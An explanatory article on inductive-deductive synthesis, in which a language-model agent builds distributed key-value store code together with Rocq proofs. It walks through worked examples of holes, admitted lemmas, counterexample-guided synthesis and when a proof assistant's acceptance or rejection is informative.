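# Inductive-deductive synthesis of verified software: a proof assistant as feedback for an AI coding agent

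## Specifications, proof assistants and the two kinds of program synthesis

Inductive deductive synthesis (IDS) is a method for producing software together with a mathematical proof that the software does what it should. A large language model writes the program and the proof in small steps. After each step, a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical arguments mechanically, accepts the work so far or rejects it with an error message. Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues at UC Berkeley, Google and UC Santa Cruz introduced and named the method in *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026). They built it for distributed key-value stores, which are databases that keep copies of their data on several machines. Their system produced verified implementations for all seven specifications they gave it.

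Researchers have known for decades how to prove programs correct, but the labour required has been the obstacle. Agarwal and colleagues cite nine to twelve months of expert work on the proof for one published key-value store, Chapar. Researchers have long hoped to remove that labour through program synthesis, the automatic construction of a program from a description of what it should do. The name IDS combines deductive synthesis, which derives a program from a proof, with inductive synthesis, which guesses programs and learns from the bad guesses. Both kinds presuppose some idea of what it means to prove a program correct, which a very small program can illustrate.

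### A counter and its specification

A formally verified program has three parts. The *specification* is a precise mathematical statement of what the program must do. The *implementation* is the code that runs. The *proof* is a machine-checkable argument that the implementation meets the specification on every input. In most verification projects, people have written all three. With IDS, a person writes the specification, and the system produces the code and the proof.

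Agarwal and colleagues explain the division with a counter. Its specification introduces a type of states, a starting state `init`, an operation `inc` that takes one state to the next, and an operation `read` that takes a state to a natural number. Two equations complete it:

- `read(init) = 0`
- `read(inc(s)) = read(s) + 1`, for every state `s`

The two equations require a fresh counter to read 0 and each increment to raise the reading by exactly one, but they don't specify how to represent the state. Agarwal and colleagues store the count as a list of identical dummy elements: `init` is the empty list, `inc` adds an element to the front, and `read` returns the length. A plain number would also work and be more efficient. So would a pair of numbers, with `inc` adding one to the first and `read` returning the sum. The specification puts no limit on memory or time, so the list satisfies it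 even though it grows with every increment.

Each choice needs its own proof, since the equations have to hold for the particular `inc` and `read`. For three-line programs, the choice makes little difference to the proof. In a large system, the data layout can determine whether the proof is manageable at all, so the freedom to choose it matters much more than this small example suggests.

One wrong choice is to store the count in an unsigned 32-bit integer. The largest value it can hold is 4,294,967,295, and the next increment wraps it round to 0, so the second equation fails for exactly one of the roughly four billion states. A test that increments the counter a million times still passes, but a proof attempt fails because it has to cover every state, and for the last one it would have to show that 0 equals 4,294,967,296.

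Tests cover only the inputs that someone tried. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, titled after a saying by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, notes an exception that Dijkstra himself accepted. If a function has finitely many inputs, testing all of them amounts to a proof. This seldom helps, because even a function of two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a machine checking a billion of them a second would need nearly 600 years. Distributed systems are harder still to test exhaustively, because their behaviour also depends on the order in which messages and requests arrive. If four clients each send ten requests to a store, the forty requests can interleave in about 4.7 × 10²¹ orders.

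### What a proof assistant does

The IDS work uses the proof assistant Rocq, which was called Coq until recently; Lean is another proof assistant. *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification with Proof Assistants* (Bayazıt, Li and Si, 2025) walks through a textbook example, the theorem that `n + 0 = n` for every natural number `n`. Calculation alone does not prove this in Rocq, because Rocq defines addition by recursion on the first number: `0 + m` computes to `m`, and `S n + m` computes to `S (n + m)`, where `S` means "the successor of". So `0 + n` reduces to `n`, but `n + 0` does not reduce while `n` is unknown.

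The person or program writing the proof first states the theorem, which Rocq displays as a *goal*, a statement still to prove. Rocq lists the *hypotheses*, the facts available at that point, above the goal; at the start there are none. The writer then issues *tactics*, commands that each perform one step of the proof. The first tactic here is `induction n`, which replaces the goal with two. One is the base case, `0 + 0 = 0`. Both sides compute to 0, so it is proved by the tactic `reflexivity`, which closes any goal whose two sides are the same. The other is the step from a number `n'` to its successor, `S n'`. Its goal is `S n' + 0 = S n'`, and the list of hypotheses now contains `n' + 0 = n'`. One tactic simplifies the left side to `S (n' + 0)`, a second uses the hypothesis to rewrite `n' + 0` as `n'`, and `reflexivity` closes the remaining goal.

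The command `Qed` follows the last tactic. The tactics have built a formal proof, and `Qed` passes it to the *kernel*, a small part of the proof assistant that only accepts or rejects finished proofs. Faulty tactics can't get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel rejects any invalid proof they produce. Whoever writes the tactics therefore doesn't have to be reliable. A language model that produces nonsense nine times out of ten wastes computing time but doesn't make the accepted theorems less trustworthy.

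The counter with its list needs a simpler proof, without induction. For the second equation, three tactics introduce an arbitrary state `s`, replace `read` and `inc` with their definitions, and simplify. Both sides are then one more than the length of `s`, so `reflexivity` completes the proof. Once a program of this kind has been proved correct, Rocq can automatically translate it into an ordinary language such as OCaml, a process called extraction. A compiler can then turn the extracted code into an executable.

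Agarwal and colleagues describe Rocq's checker as free of both false positives and false negatives, in contrast to tests, static analysis (which approximates a program's behaviour from its text and so raises false alarms) and a language model's assessment of the code. This is true only of the question the kernel decides, which is whether a given proof establishes a given statement. When the kernel rejects a proof, the program may be wrong, or the proof may be a poor attempt at something true. Much of the difficulty in running such a system comes from not knowing which of these has happened.

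Proofs of real software are long. Bayazıt and colleagues cite a verification of a widely used Haskell data structure library that needed 8.9 lines of proof for every line of code.

### Solver-backed verifiers and coding agents

Other tools do not require the user to write individual proof steps. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, or Verus, which verifies Rust programs, the programmer writes the code, its specification and some annotations. The tool translates these into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver, usually an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver, which decides whether a formula about numbers, arrays and the like is true. Alur, Bodik and colleagues note in *Syntax-Guided Synthesis* that this problem is intractable in general, but that modern solvers handle instances with thousands of variables.

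The annotations matter most where there are loops. *LLM-based Program Synthesis in Correctness-by-Construction Engineering*, by Kodetzki, Grimm and colleagues, works through a program that finds the position of the largest element in an array. The program stores the position of the largest element so far as `i` and moves a second position, `j`, along the array, setting `i` to `j` whenever the element at `j` is larger than the one at `i`. A solver cannot follow the loop through an unknown number of passes, so it needs a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true before the loop and stays true after each pass. Here, the invariant is that `i` is the position of the largest among the first `j` elements. That leaves three finite questions: whether the invariant holds at the start, whether each pass preserves it, and whether it implies the specification when `j` reaches the end of the array. A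 solver can often settle all three without help.

When the solver cannot find a proof, the user adds an intermediate assertion or a better invariant and tries again. The skill is in finding the right annotations instead of the proof steps that Rocq or Lean would need. Anyone relying on a Dafny proof must normally trust the solver and the translation into formulas, which together are far larger than a kernel. Agarwal and colleagues chose Rocq because its libraries and tools are mature, and they expect the method to carry over to Lean and Verus.

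A language model on its own only produces text. A developer turns it into an *agent* by running it in a loop. The surrounding software gives the model a task and some files, carries out the edits and commands the model writes, adds the results (such as a compiler error or a failed test) to the text the model reads next, and calls the model again. The loop ends when the work passes some check or the budget runs out. An agent can correct only the errors that its feedback reveals. Most coding agents get test results or comments from other agents, and systems that search for new algorithms get a numerical score. IDS uses the same loop but replaces the tests with a proof assistant.

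### Deriving a program from a proof

In a lecture at the University of Washington, Torlak, in *Program Synthesis*, writes the whole problem of synthesis as one formula. Slightly simplified, it reads

∃P ∀x φ(P, x)

or in words: there is a program P such that, for every input x, the specification φ holds of what P does with x. One can treat the formula as a theorem to prove or as a space of programs to search. The first approach is deductive synthesis, the second inductive.

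The classic account of the deductive approach is *A Deductive Approach To Program Synthesis* by Manna and Waldinger (1980). They consider specifications of the form "given an input a that satisfies condition P, find an output z such that R(a, z)". For the integer square root of a number n, the condition R is that z² ≤ n < (z + 1)². For sorting, it is that z is an ordered rearrangement of the input list. Neither condition includes a method for computing z. To get a program, one proves that a suitable output exists for every input that satisfies P. The proof has to be *constructive*, meaning that it must show how to find the output, whereas an ordinary existence proof might only show that the absence of an output would lead to a contradiction. One can then extract from the proof a program that computes z.

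For example, a program that finds the maximum of two numbers can be derived from a proof. The theorem is that for any x and y there is a z such that z ≥ x, z ≥ y, and z is equal to x or to y. The last requirement gives two cases. If z = x, then z ≥ x holds trivially and z ≥ y becomes x ≥ y, so x is a suitable output whenever x ≥ y. By the same reasoning, y is a suitable output whenever y ≥ x. At least one of these conditions always holds, which proves the theorem. The case split in the proof becomes the "if" in the program: if x ≤ y then return y, otherwise return x.

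Loops and recursion come from mathematical induction. In the square root example, we can prove by induction on n that a suitable output exists. For n = 0, the output 0 is suitable. If z is a suitable output for n, then z + 1 is suitable for n + 1 when (z + 1)² ≤ n + 1, and otherwise z still is. The corresponding program computes the root of n + 1 by first computing the root of n and then making one comparison. It is correct but slow, taking n steps. The choice of proof is also a choice of algorithm, and a proof that narrows down the answer by halving would yield a much faster program from the same specification.

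Manna and Waldinger record all this in a table with one column for established facts, one for goals and one for the piece of program that goes with each row. Rules of inference add rows. When a row's goal is "true" and its program entry uses only operations of the target language, that entry is the finished program. In a report version with the same title, Manna and Waldinger (1978) explain that they thought the approach worth reviving because earlier synthesis systems based on theorem proving had trouble representing induction, and so had trouble producing programs that loop. They also concede that no implementation existed yet and that they had set aside strategy, the question of which rule to apply when.

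In his Turing Award lecture, *The Humble Programmer*, Dijkstra (1972) had already recommended something similar to human programmers. He argued that writing a program first and proving it afterwards only adds to the programmer's burden, and advised letting proof and program "grow hand in hand". The discipline that developed from this and related work is called correctness by construction. As Kodetzki and colleagues describe it, the developer starts with a precondition and a postcondition with a gap between them, and fills the gap by applying refinement rules for assignments, loops and so on. Each rule has a side condition, and if all the side conditions hold, the finished program is correct. Mistakes appear at the step that introduced them. The developer still has to choose the rules and write the individual statements, though language models have begun to write the statements. On 57 specifications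 from earlier case studies, the best of the four models that Kodetzki and colleagues tried got 80.7 per cent right.

### Guessing, checking and learning from counterexamples

Inductive synthesis, by contrast, in its oldest form takes a few input-output examples and looks for a program that fits them, as a spreadsheet does when it completes a column from the first few entries. A program can fit every example and still be wrong on all other inputs. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) addressed this problem by adding a verifier, and the resulting method is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis.

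The hard part of ∃P ∀x φ(P, x) is the "for every x", which the method temporarily replaces with a short list of inputs. One component proposes a program that is correct on every input in the list. A second component, the verifier, searches for any input on which that program is wrong. If there is none, the program is correct and the process ends. Otherwise, the input is added to the list, and the first component has to find a program that handles it too.

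In the maximum example, the list might begin with the single input (3, 1), for which the answer is 3. The proposer can start with "return x", which fits this input and is about as short as a program can be. The verifier then uses a solver to search for values of x and y on which the program violates the specification. Any pair with y greater than x is a counterexample. If the solver returns (1, 2), "return x" gives 1 instead of 2, so the next program must return 3 on the first pair and 2 on the second. "Return y" fails on the first pair, and every constant fails on at least one of them. The next candidate is "if x ≤ y then y, otherwise x", and the verifier finds no counterexample to it. If the proposer had instead produced "if x ≤ 1 then y, otherwise x", which also fits both examples, the verifier would have refuted it with (1, 0) and the loop would have continued.

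Alur and colleagues record an actual run on this problem, by an algorithm that tries expressions in order of size. It too began with "return x", which the verifier refuted with the pair (0, 1). The verifier then refuted "return y" with (1, 0). The constant 1 is correct on both pairs, and the verifier refuted it with (0, 0). The sum of the two numbers is correct on all three pairs, but on (1, 1) it gives 2 instead of 1. The fifth candidate was the comparison, which the verifier accepted.

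The algorithm generated about 200 expressions on the way, but sent only these five to the verifier. The accumulated counterexamples eliminated the rest cheaply.

In Solar-Lezama and colleagues' system the programmer also helps by writing a *sketch*, a program with the intended structure but with holes in place of the awkward constants. One sketch, `~(x + ??) & (x + ??)`, isolates the rightmost 0 in a string of bits, and the system finds that the first hole should be 0 and the second 1. A much larger sketch covers a round of the encryption standard AES, with lookup tables totalling 32,768 unknown bits. The system filled in the tables after 655 iterations of the loop and a little over an hour of solver time, and the finished cipher ran within 10 per cent of the speed of a hand-optimised version. An AES round takes a 128-bit block and a key, so 655 examples are a tiny fraction of the possible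 inputs. Across their benchmarks, the number of examples needed rose with the number of unknown bits in the sketch and had little to do with the number of inputs the program could receive.

### Why both methods stayed with small functions

Even so, neither tradition came close to synthesizing a database. The deductive method had sound rules but no good way to choose among them. At each step many rules apply, and most lead nowhere. Someone also has to know the problem well enough to supply the axioms of its domain. *Deductive Synthesis Of The Unification Algorithm* (Manna and Waldinger, 1981) took 44 journal pages to derive a single substantial algorithm, which makes two symbolic expressions identical by substituting for their variables.

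The inductive method was limited by the number of possible programs. One of Solar-Lezama and colleagues' benchmarks was a routine that counts the 1s in a binary word. Finding the constants took 0.08 seconds for 4-bit words, 1.1 seconds for 8-bit words and 17 minutes for 16-bit words. Alur and colleagues tried three solvers on a function that finds an element's position in a sorted sequence, and none of them got beyond sequences of length four within the five-minute limit; the more specialised system descended from the 2006 work reached length seven. The guarantees were also limited, because Solar-Lezama and colleagues considered only finite programs, those with inputs of bounded size and a bounded number of steps. This includes multiplying matrices of a fixed size, but excludes searching a tree of arbitrary size or running a server that has to answer requests indefinitely.

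Alur and colleagues remark that the difficulty in all their benchmarks came from the size of the space of functions, never from checking whether a given candidate was correct. Solar-Lezama and colleagues found that a hint about structure made the search much faster. In another run of the 16-bit counting problem, a full search took 1,594 seconds, but the search took only 22 seconds when the programmer revealed just that a certain shift starts at one and grows by multiplication. Checking was therefore practical, but the field lacked a source of good guesses about the shape of a solution. A language model trained on many programs and proofs is such a source, and a checker can make up for its unreliability.

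### What IDS takes from each

In the deductive half of IDS, a language-model agent follows a given *strategy*, which is a high-level design or an idea for the proof. It extends the code and the proof together, and Rocq checks the unfinished state after each step. The inductive half learns from strategies that fail. When a strategy stops making progress, a second agent examines what failed and suggests either some help with the proof or a new design, and the deductive half resumes.

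Proofs about a distributed store require plenty of strategy. Agarwal and colleagues show what happens when the counter is distributed across machines. Its second equation becomes a requirement called read-your-writes. A client that increments the counter and then reads it must see its own increments, whichever machine answers. A single number on each machine is no longer enough, so each machine has to keep one entry per client, recording how many of that client's increments have reached it. The machine can then check whether it is up to date enough to answer. The original counter's proof took four tactics, but this one needs dozens of *lemmas*, smaller statements that somebody has to formulate and prove separately.

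IDS is "inductive" and "deductive" in a looser sense than the older methods, and Agarwal and colleagues say only that those methods inspired them. In Manna and Waldinger's system, the inference rules produce the program, so a wrong program cannot arise. In IDS, the model proposes code in the ordinary way and Rocq accepts or rejects it moments later. The inductive half has moved further from its original. A counterexample such as (1, 2) proves that "return x" is wrong, but a stalled strategy does not prove that the design is wrong. The design may be sound and the proof simply hard, in which case discarding the design is a mistake that no checker will report. Learning from failed strategies therefore depends on a language model's judgement, and the guarantee of correctness rests entirely on the proof that Rocq finally accepts.

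Earlier work had also combined induction with deduction. Counterexample-guided synthesis uses a deductive verifier, though Alur and colleagues note that people still call the combination "inductive synthesis". IDS differs in that it collects and learns from failed designs rather than inputs on which a program failed.

The word "inductive" in the name has the sense it has in philosophy and machine learning, generalising from cases, which can lead to false conclusions. Mathematical induction, used above to prove `n + 0 = n`, is a rule of strict proof and belongs to the deductive half of IDS. The proofs that IDS produces for its key-value stores use it to link each state of the implementation to a state of the specification.

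## Building code and proof together, with gaps left open

A proof assistant normally checks finished proofs, but IDS needs its feedback while most of the program is still missing. The agent therefore marks unfinished pieces of code or proof as *holes*, and Rocq checks everything around them.

Rocq's usual marker is the command `Admitted`, which takes the place of the `Qed` that would end a finished proof. The *proof mode* page of Coq's reference manual explains that `Admitted` gives up the proof and declares the statement an axiom. Later proofs can then use the statement as if it were proved. Lean's marker is `sorry`. It relies on an axiom that can prove anything, as Lean's reference manual warns, so it should not appear in a finished proof.

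Agarwal and colleagues show a half-built version of the counter that stores its count as the length of a list. The state type, `init` and `read` are complete. The body of `inc` and the proof that `read(inc(s)) = read(s) + 1` are still holes. The other equation, `read(init) = 0`, does not involve `inc` and is already proved. Rocq accepts the file with both holes open. The holes depend on each other because the code the agent later writes for `inc` has to make the open equation true.

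Rocq can check code and proofs together because it treats both as typed expressions. For example, the type of `read` is "function from states to natural numbers". A theorem's statement is also a type, and a proof of the theorem is an expression of that type. A file *type-checks* if every expression in it has the type its context requires, which for a proof means proving the stated theorem.

In IDS, the agent starts with holes and plans its work around them, but some Lean systems handle holes differently. *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) describes an agent whose software deletes every `sorry` before compiling, so that Lean reports the goals open there instead of skipping them. *MechMath* (2026) starts with a complete but faulty proof, replaces each failing block with `sorry` until the rest compiles, and then treats the open goals as separate tasks.

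### Three moves forward and two ways back

The agent that writes the code and proofs has three ways to advance:

- *Define*: write or extend a type or a function, with holes in the body if necessary. In a key-value store, for example, the agent might introduce a record for a stored entry and leave open the part that lists the entry's dependencies.
- *Prove*: replace an `Admitted` with tactics that end in `Qed`, or extend a partial proof.
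- *Decompose*: state a helper lemma, admit it, and use it straight away in the proof of a lemma that is already there. The helper's own proof comes later.

After each move the surrounding software runs Rocq on the file. If Rocq finds no error, the software saves the state, and the saved states form a tree that the agent can return to. If there is an error, the agent can *repair* the step by trying something else on the same goal. It might use `induction` where it had used `destruct`, a tactic that splits a value into its possible forms but provides no induction hypothesis. Or it can *revert* to an earlier saved state and choose a different move. Its instructions suggest reverting when the same error has come up three or more times. (Recognising that a whole design has failed is a harder problem, which IDS gives to a different agent.)

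The instructions also require the file to type-check after every move and the agent to close every hole before reporting that it has finished. The agent may not change the specification or use `Axiom`, `Hypothesis` or `Parameter`, Rocq's other commands for introducing something without proof or definition.

An admitted lemma is an axiom, but allowing `Admitted` and forbidding `Axiom` makes it easier to check whether the work is complete. If `Admitted` and `admit`, which skips a single goal inside a proof, are the only ways to leave something unproved, a script can check by counting them. Agarwal and colleagues don't follow this strictly in their worked example, where they use `Parameter` for missing code, but no `Parameter` remains in the final file.

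### A worked example

The example function, `all_less_than`, takes a list of natural numbers and a bound `n`, and should return true exactly when every number in the list is less than `n`. The theorem to prove is that, for every list `l` and every `n`, `all_less_than l n = true` if and only if all elements of `l` are less than `n`. In Rocq, a list is either empty or a first element `x` followed by a remaining list `xs`, written `x :: xs`.

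| Step | Code for the empty list | Code for `x :: xs` | Holes in code | Holes in proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | none | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | open | open | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | `true` | open | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | `true` | if `x < n`, open; otherwise open | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | `true` | if `x < n`, check `xs`; otherwise open | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | `true` | if `x < n`, check `xs`; otherwise `false` | 0 | 0 |

**Step 0** is the bare specification. The function is only a name with a type, and the theorem is admitted. Rocq accepts the file although it contains no program.

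In **Step 1**, the agent decides to process the list from the front, so it splits the problem into two cases, the empty list and `x :: xs`. It puts a stub, a named placeholder without a body, in each case. It also states one helper lemma per case and admits both without proof. The main theorem now has a complete proof by induction on the list, using the corresponding helper in each case.

This version contains a mistake that Agarwal and colleagues do not mention, though the file still type-checks. The stub for `x :: xs` receives `x` and `xs` but not `n`, so its answer cannot depend on the bound. For the list containing only 0, the answer must be true with a bound of 1 and false with a bound of 0, but the stub returns the same value for both. No code of that type can satisfy the admitted lemma, so the lemma implies a contradiction, and Rocq would accept a proof of 0 = 1 that used it. The mistake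 is probably just a slip in the write-up, since the missing argument appears at Step 3 without comment.

**Step 2** fills in the empty case with `true` and proves its lemma. The left side of the equivalence is then `true = true`. The right side is the claim that every element of the empty list is less than `n`, which holds because there are no elements. The lemma would be unprovable if this case returned `false`. The faulty stub for the other case is still in place, and Rocq again accepts the file.

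**Step 3** adds the bound. The code for `x :: xs` now tests whether `x` is less than `n`, with a stub for each outcome, and these stubs do receive `n`. The agent splits the helper lemma into one lemma for `x < n` and one for the opposite case. Both lemmas also gain the hypothesis that the function gives the right answer on `xs`. The induction in the main proof provides this hypothesis, which becomes necessary as soon as the code calls itself.

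**Step 4** fills in the branch for `x < n` with the recursive call `all_less_than xs n`. Rocq allows a function to call itself on a smaller part of its input, and `xs` is part of `x :: xs`. To prove the lemma, the agent first uses `x < n` to simplify the test, so the whole list has the same answer as `xs`. By the hypothesis, that answer is true exactly when all elements of `xs` are less than `n`. Since `x` is also less than `n`, the equivalence holds for `x :: xs`.

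**Step 5** deals with an `x` that is not less than `n`. The agent's first attempt is to recurse here as well, skipping the offending element and checking the others. As code this is unobjectionable. The call returns a Boolean, as it should, and it works on a smaller list, so the definition type-checks. The lemma for this branch, however, now says:

`all_less_than xs n = true` if and only if all elements of `x :: xs` are less than `n`.

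Let `x` be 5, `n` be 3 and `xs` be empty. The left side is true because the function returns true on an empty list. The right side requires 5 < 3, so the equivalence fails and no sequence of tactics can prove it. Because both branches recurse, the function now returns true for every list, which makes it useless.

Agarwal and colleagues give the numbers 5 and 3 to explain to the reader why the proof fails. Rocq reports only that a proof attempt failed, without finding these numbers. A natural attempt ends with `x < n` as the goal and a hypothesis that `x` is not less than `n`. That is a strong hint, and a capable model may well use it to work out a counterexample itself.

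The second attempt returns `false`. The left side of the equivalence becomes `false = true`, which is impossible. The right side would imply `x < n`, which contradicts the case this branch handles. Both sides are false, so the equivalence holds. Rocq accepts the final file, which contains the function, four helper lemmas and the main theorem, with no holes.

The agent exposed the mistake by trying to prove the lemma immediately. If it had written the recursive call and left the lemma admitted, Rocq would have accepted a file containing a complete but wrong program, and the number of holes would have gone down.

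### What it means when Rocq accepts unfinished work

Let *S* be the theorem that the program meets its specification, and let *h*₁ to *h*ₙ be the statements that the agent has admitted. When Rocq accepts the file, its kernel has checked a proof of

*h*₁ → *h*₂ → … → *h*ₙ → *S*

or in words: if all the admitted statements are true, the specification holds. Where code is missing too, the claim covers every way of filling it in. For any code of the right type, if the admitted statements are true of that code, then so is *S*. Rocq can print the list of premises. The command `Print Assumptions`, described in Coq's *Chapter 6 Vernacular commands*, shows everything unproved on which a theorem depends.

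The implication is also true when a premise is false, so Rocq's acceptance does not show that the agent can close the holes. At Step 0 the only admitted statement is *S* itself, so the file proves that *S* implies *S*. At Steps 1 and 2 the admitted lemma for `x :: xs` is false whatever code replaces the stub, so the agent can never close all the holes in those files.

Rocq's acceptance of a partial file shows that the program will meet its specification if the gaps can be filled, but not that they can be filled. Agarwal and colleagues make a stronger claim. They say that Rocq's checker has no false positives or false negatives, that its verdict extends to partial code, and that a "yes" therefore "keeps the design on track". They also say that Rocq's acceptance of their half-built counter shows that the list is consistent with the work so far. But suppose the agent had chosen a type with only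 one possible state, and a `read` that always returns 0. It could prove `read(init) = 0` immediately and leave `inc` and the other equation open. Rocq would accept this file too, although no `inc` could raise the reading to 1.

Similarly, when a tactic inside a single proof replaces a goal with new ones, Rocq checks that the new goals are enough to prove the old one, but not that they are true. Take the goal "`x < n` or `n ≤ x`", which holds for all numbers. The tactic `left` chooses the first half, leaving `x < n` as the goal. Rocq accepts the step, but from then on the proof cannot succeed, because `x < n` is false when, for example, `x` is 5 and `n` is 3.

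Temporary gaps do not endanger the final result. Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026) explain why for their own Lean system in *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*. One can order the lemmas so that each depends only on earlier ones. If every lemma has an accepted proof, then each holds in turn, up to the main theorem. A false lemma never gets a proof, so a file that contains one never reaches zero holes. The agent only loses the time it spends before noticing that the lemma is false.

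### How common false lemmas are, and how to find them

In other provers that work with holes, false intermediate statements are common. *Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a Lean system that plans a mathematical proof as a network of lemmas, admits them all without proof, and then tries to prove each one. If a lemma seems false, the system can try to prove its negation instead. It disproved at least one of its own lemmas on 292 (43 per cent) of the 672 university competition problems in a benchmark. The true share of problems with a false lemma may be higher, since the system may not have refuted every false lemma.

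One of these lemmas was that every non-decreasing function *f* from the natural numbers to the integers that respects multiplication is a power function, such as *n*² or *n*³. The function that is always 0 meets these conditions but is not a power function, because every power function equals 1 at *n* = 1. The system used this counterexample to prove the lemma false, added the condition *f*(1) = 1 and rebuilt the surrounding lemmas. Another lemma had the binary digits of a number in the wrong order, and the system had to drop a chain of later lemmas that relied on it.

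These are competition problems, and the system used a relatively cheap model, so the rate may be quite different for a stronger model building a database. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) offers some evidence from systems software. It reports on one theorem for which a language model proposed 8,445 proof steps. Of these steps, 44.2 per cent led to duplicates, and the system found counterexamples for 52.3 per cent of the remaining proof states. This is a single theorem, chosen to show the benefit of filtering, but the proof assistant had executed each step that led to a state with a counterexample without error.

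The filtering relied on two tools that look for counterexamples, one by random testing and the other by searching small finite models. *SeQLean* (2026) applies random testing to database queries in Lean. To check a claim that two queries are equivalent, it generates many small databases, runs both queries on each, and looks for one where the results differ. It then shrinks that database to a minimal example. Lean can also check counterexamples proposed by a language model. Yao and colleagues' system runs random tests on each proposed helper lemma, and has a language model examine it, before trying to prove it.

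Such tests can refute a lemma but cannot confirm it. *CIll* (2026), which uses a language model to propose helper assertions about systems that move from state to state, searches for violations within a limited number of steps, so it misses false assertions that first fail in longer runs. It leaves the language model to detect these later, if it can, from the failure of every attempt to prove them. Testing distributed stores has the same limitation, because many of their errors appear only after a long and unusual sequence of messages.

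Missing code is a further obstacle for IDS, because testing a lemma about a function requires running the function, and a stub doesn't run. Random inputs could not have exposed the faulty lemma at Step 1, so someone had to notice that it places incompatible requirements on the same value. Testing becomes possible once the code is written, and a few small random lists would almost certainly have been enough on the first attempt at Step 5. Agarwal and colleagues do not include such a search in the inner loop, where Rocq's type-checker is the only source of feedback, though it would be a small addition.

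The agent can also learn more from Rocq's acceptance by choosing which holes to close first. If it proves the easy lemmas and admits the doubtful ones, it may get many acceptances and learn very little. This risk is greatest when one hole contains all the difficulty. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) has a model review proof outlines and reject any that contain false lemmas or that compile only because a single `sorry` replaces the step that combines the lemmas into the final result.

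For the same reason, the number of holes is a poor measure of progress, although IDS uses it to notice when work has stalled. In the `all_less_than` example, the number rises twice before reaching zero, both times because the agent decomposed the problem sensibly. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), which describes a project to translate a body of logic into Lean, rejects the measure outright. The project's reviewers count a faithful statement with a `sorry` as progress, and revert a proved statement if it misrepresents the original.

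Yao and colleagues' system records which results are still conditional. A lemma is *stable* only when Lean has accepted its proof and everything it depends on is also stable. Until then it is *provisional*. Other proofs may use a provisional lemma, but the system records which ones do. If the lemma turns out to be false, the system discards exactly the work that depended on it. IDS, by contrast, saves entire states of the file, so an agent that reverts to a point before a bad lemma may also lose sound work done afterwards.

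### What it means when Rocq rejects a step

Agarwal and colleagues say that a "no" rules out the current design before the agent commits more work to it. In an appendix they call the error message from a failed step "a concrete witness that the candidate cannot close as written". Rocq has rejected only the text as written, so a small change may be enough to fix it.

For example, Rocq rejects `reflexivity` as the whole proof of `n + 0 = n`, although the theorem is true and has a short proof by induction. At Step 5, Rocq rejected an attempt to prove something false. In both cases the agent sees a failed tactic and an open goal, and it has to work out for itself whether the statement is false or needs a different proof.

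Rocq can also give a false negative by rejecting code whose algorithm is sound. For example, a function that keeps halving a number until it reaches 0 will always stop, but Rocq rejects the obvious recursive definition because its termination check does not recognise half of a number as a smaller part of that number. Programmers get round this by writing the function differently or by proving separately that it terminates.

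Repeated failure to find a proof is stronger evidence than a single failure, but it still isn't conclusive. Chung and colleagues describe a lemma about polynomials of degree five on which their prover used its whole budget without success. It classified the lemma as true but too hard to prove in one go, and suggested splitting it into cases. In the next round the system did this and proved every case.

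To show that a lemma is false, the agent must prove its negation, and the kernel can check that proof as reliably as any other. At Step 5, the agent could easily have proved the negation using the numbers 5 and 3. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* makes this routine. When the search for a proof stalls, its software tries to construct a counterexample. If it finds one, it stops trying to prove the statement and investigates how the error arose.

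A lemma can be false because the program is wrong or because the lemma lacks a condition. The counterexample at Step 5 shows an error in the program, since the function returns true for the list containing only 5 and the bound 3, contrary to the specification. The false lemma about power functions only lacked a condition, and the theorem it was meant to support was true. In a distributed store, a lemma may be false for states that the system can never reach. The code may then be correct, and the agent needs to add a hypothesis that excludes those states. Choosing between these explanations takes judgement about the design, which the kernel does not provide.

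### An earlier search over partial programs

Checking a program while a language model is still writing it predates IDS. Brandfonbrener, Henniger and colleagues (2024), in *VerMCTS*, combined a language model with a verifier and Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores a tree of choices and returns more often to branches that have scored well. The model extended a program in Dafny or Coq a line or a command at a time. Once there was enough text to check, the verifier scored it +1 if everything so far was valid and −1 if not. The search kept valid extensions and discarded the others.

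Brandfonbrener and colleagues treated a score of +1 as an upper bound on how well the program could turn out, because a partial program that passes may have no successful completion. They treated −1 as final because their method only adds text at the end, which cannot fix an error already in the program. An IDS agent can change any line outside the specification, so for IDS a rejection is final only for the exact text that Rocq checked.

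The method helped a fairly weak model. On fifteen small problems, such as reversing a list and proving properties of the result, it raised the success rate within 5,000 tokens by about 30 percentage points over repeatedly generating whole programs. In Coq, generating whole programs never succeeded within that limit. Brandfonbrener and colleagues could not solve four of the problems with any method they tried. They attributed part of the limitation to the lack of lookahead in the scores, and observed that checking Coq after every command does little for longer proofs, which need planning.

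Holes let IDS plan. The agent can state the lemmas it expects to need, and Rocq can confirm that they would be sufficient before the agent has proved any of them. If Rocq accepts the plan, it would work if the agent could close the remaining holes, so the agent should next work on the one it is least confident it can close. If Rocq rejects it, the agent should change the last step. It should abandon the lemma or the design only if it has a counterexample or some other argument that the lemma or design itself is at fault.

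## Checking during construction compared with checking at the end

IDS uses *interleaved checking*, in which Rocq checks the code and the proof after every step. An alternative is *end-only checking*, in which an agent finishes the implementation before trying to prove it correct.

An invented example illustrates how much the timing of checks could matter. Suppose a program takes ten design decisions, and the developer gets each one right with probability 0.7. With end-only checking, a complete build is right with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.028, so the developer needs about 35 builds on average, or roughly 350 decisions. With interleaved checking, the developer repeats each decision until it is right, which takes 1/0.7 attempts on average, or about 14 in total.

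The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that each one shows up as soon as the developer makes it, and that the check at the end does not locate the fault. If the end check did identify the first wrong decision, and the developer kept everything before it, about 5 builds and 34 decisions would be enough. Most of the saving therefore comes from knowing where the fault is, which a good error message about a finished program can also provide.

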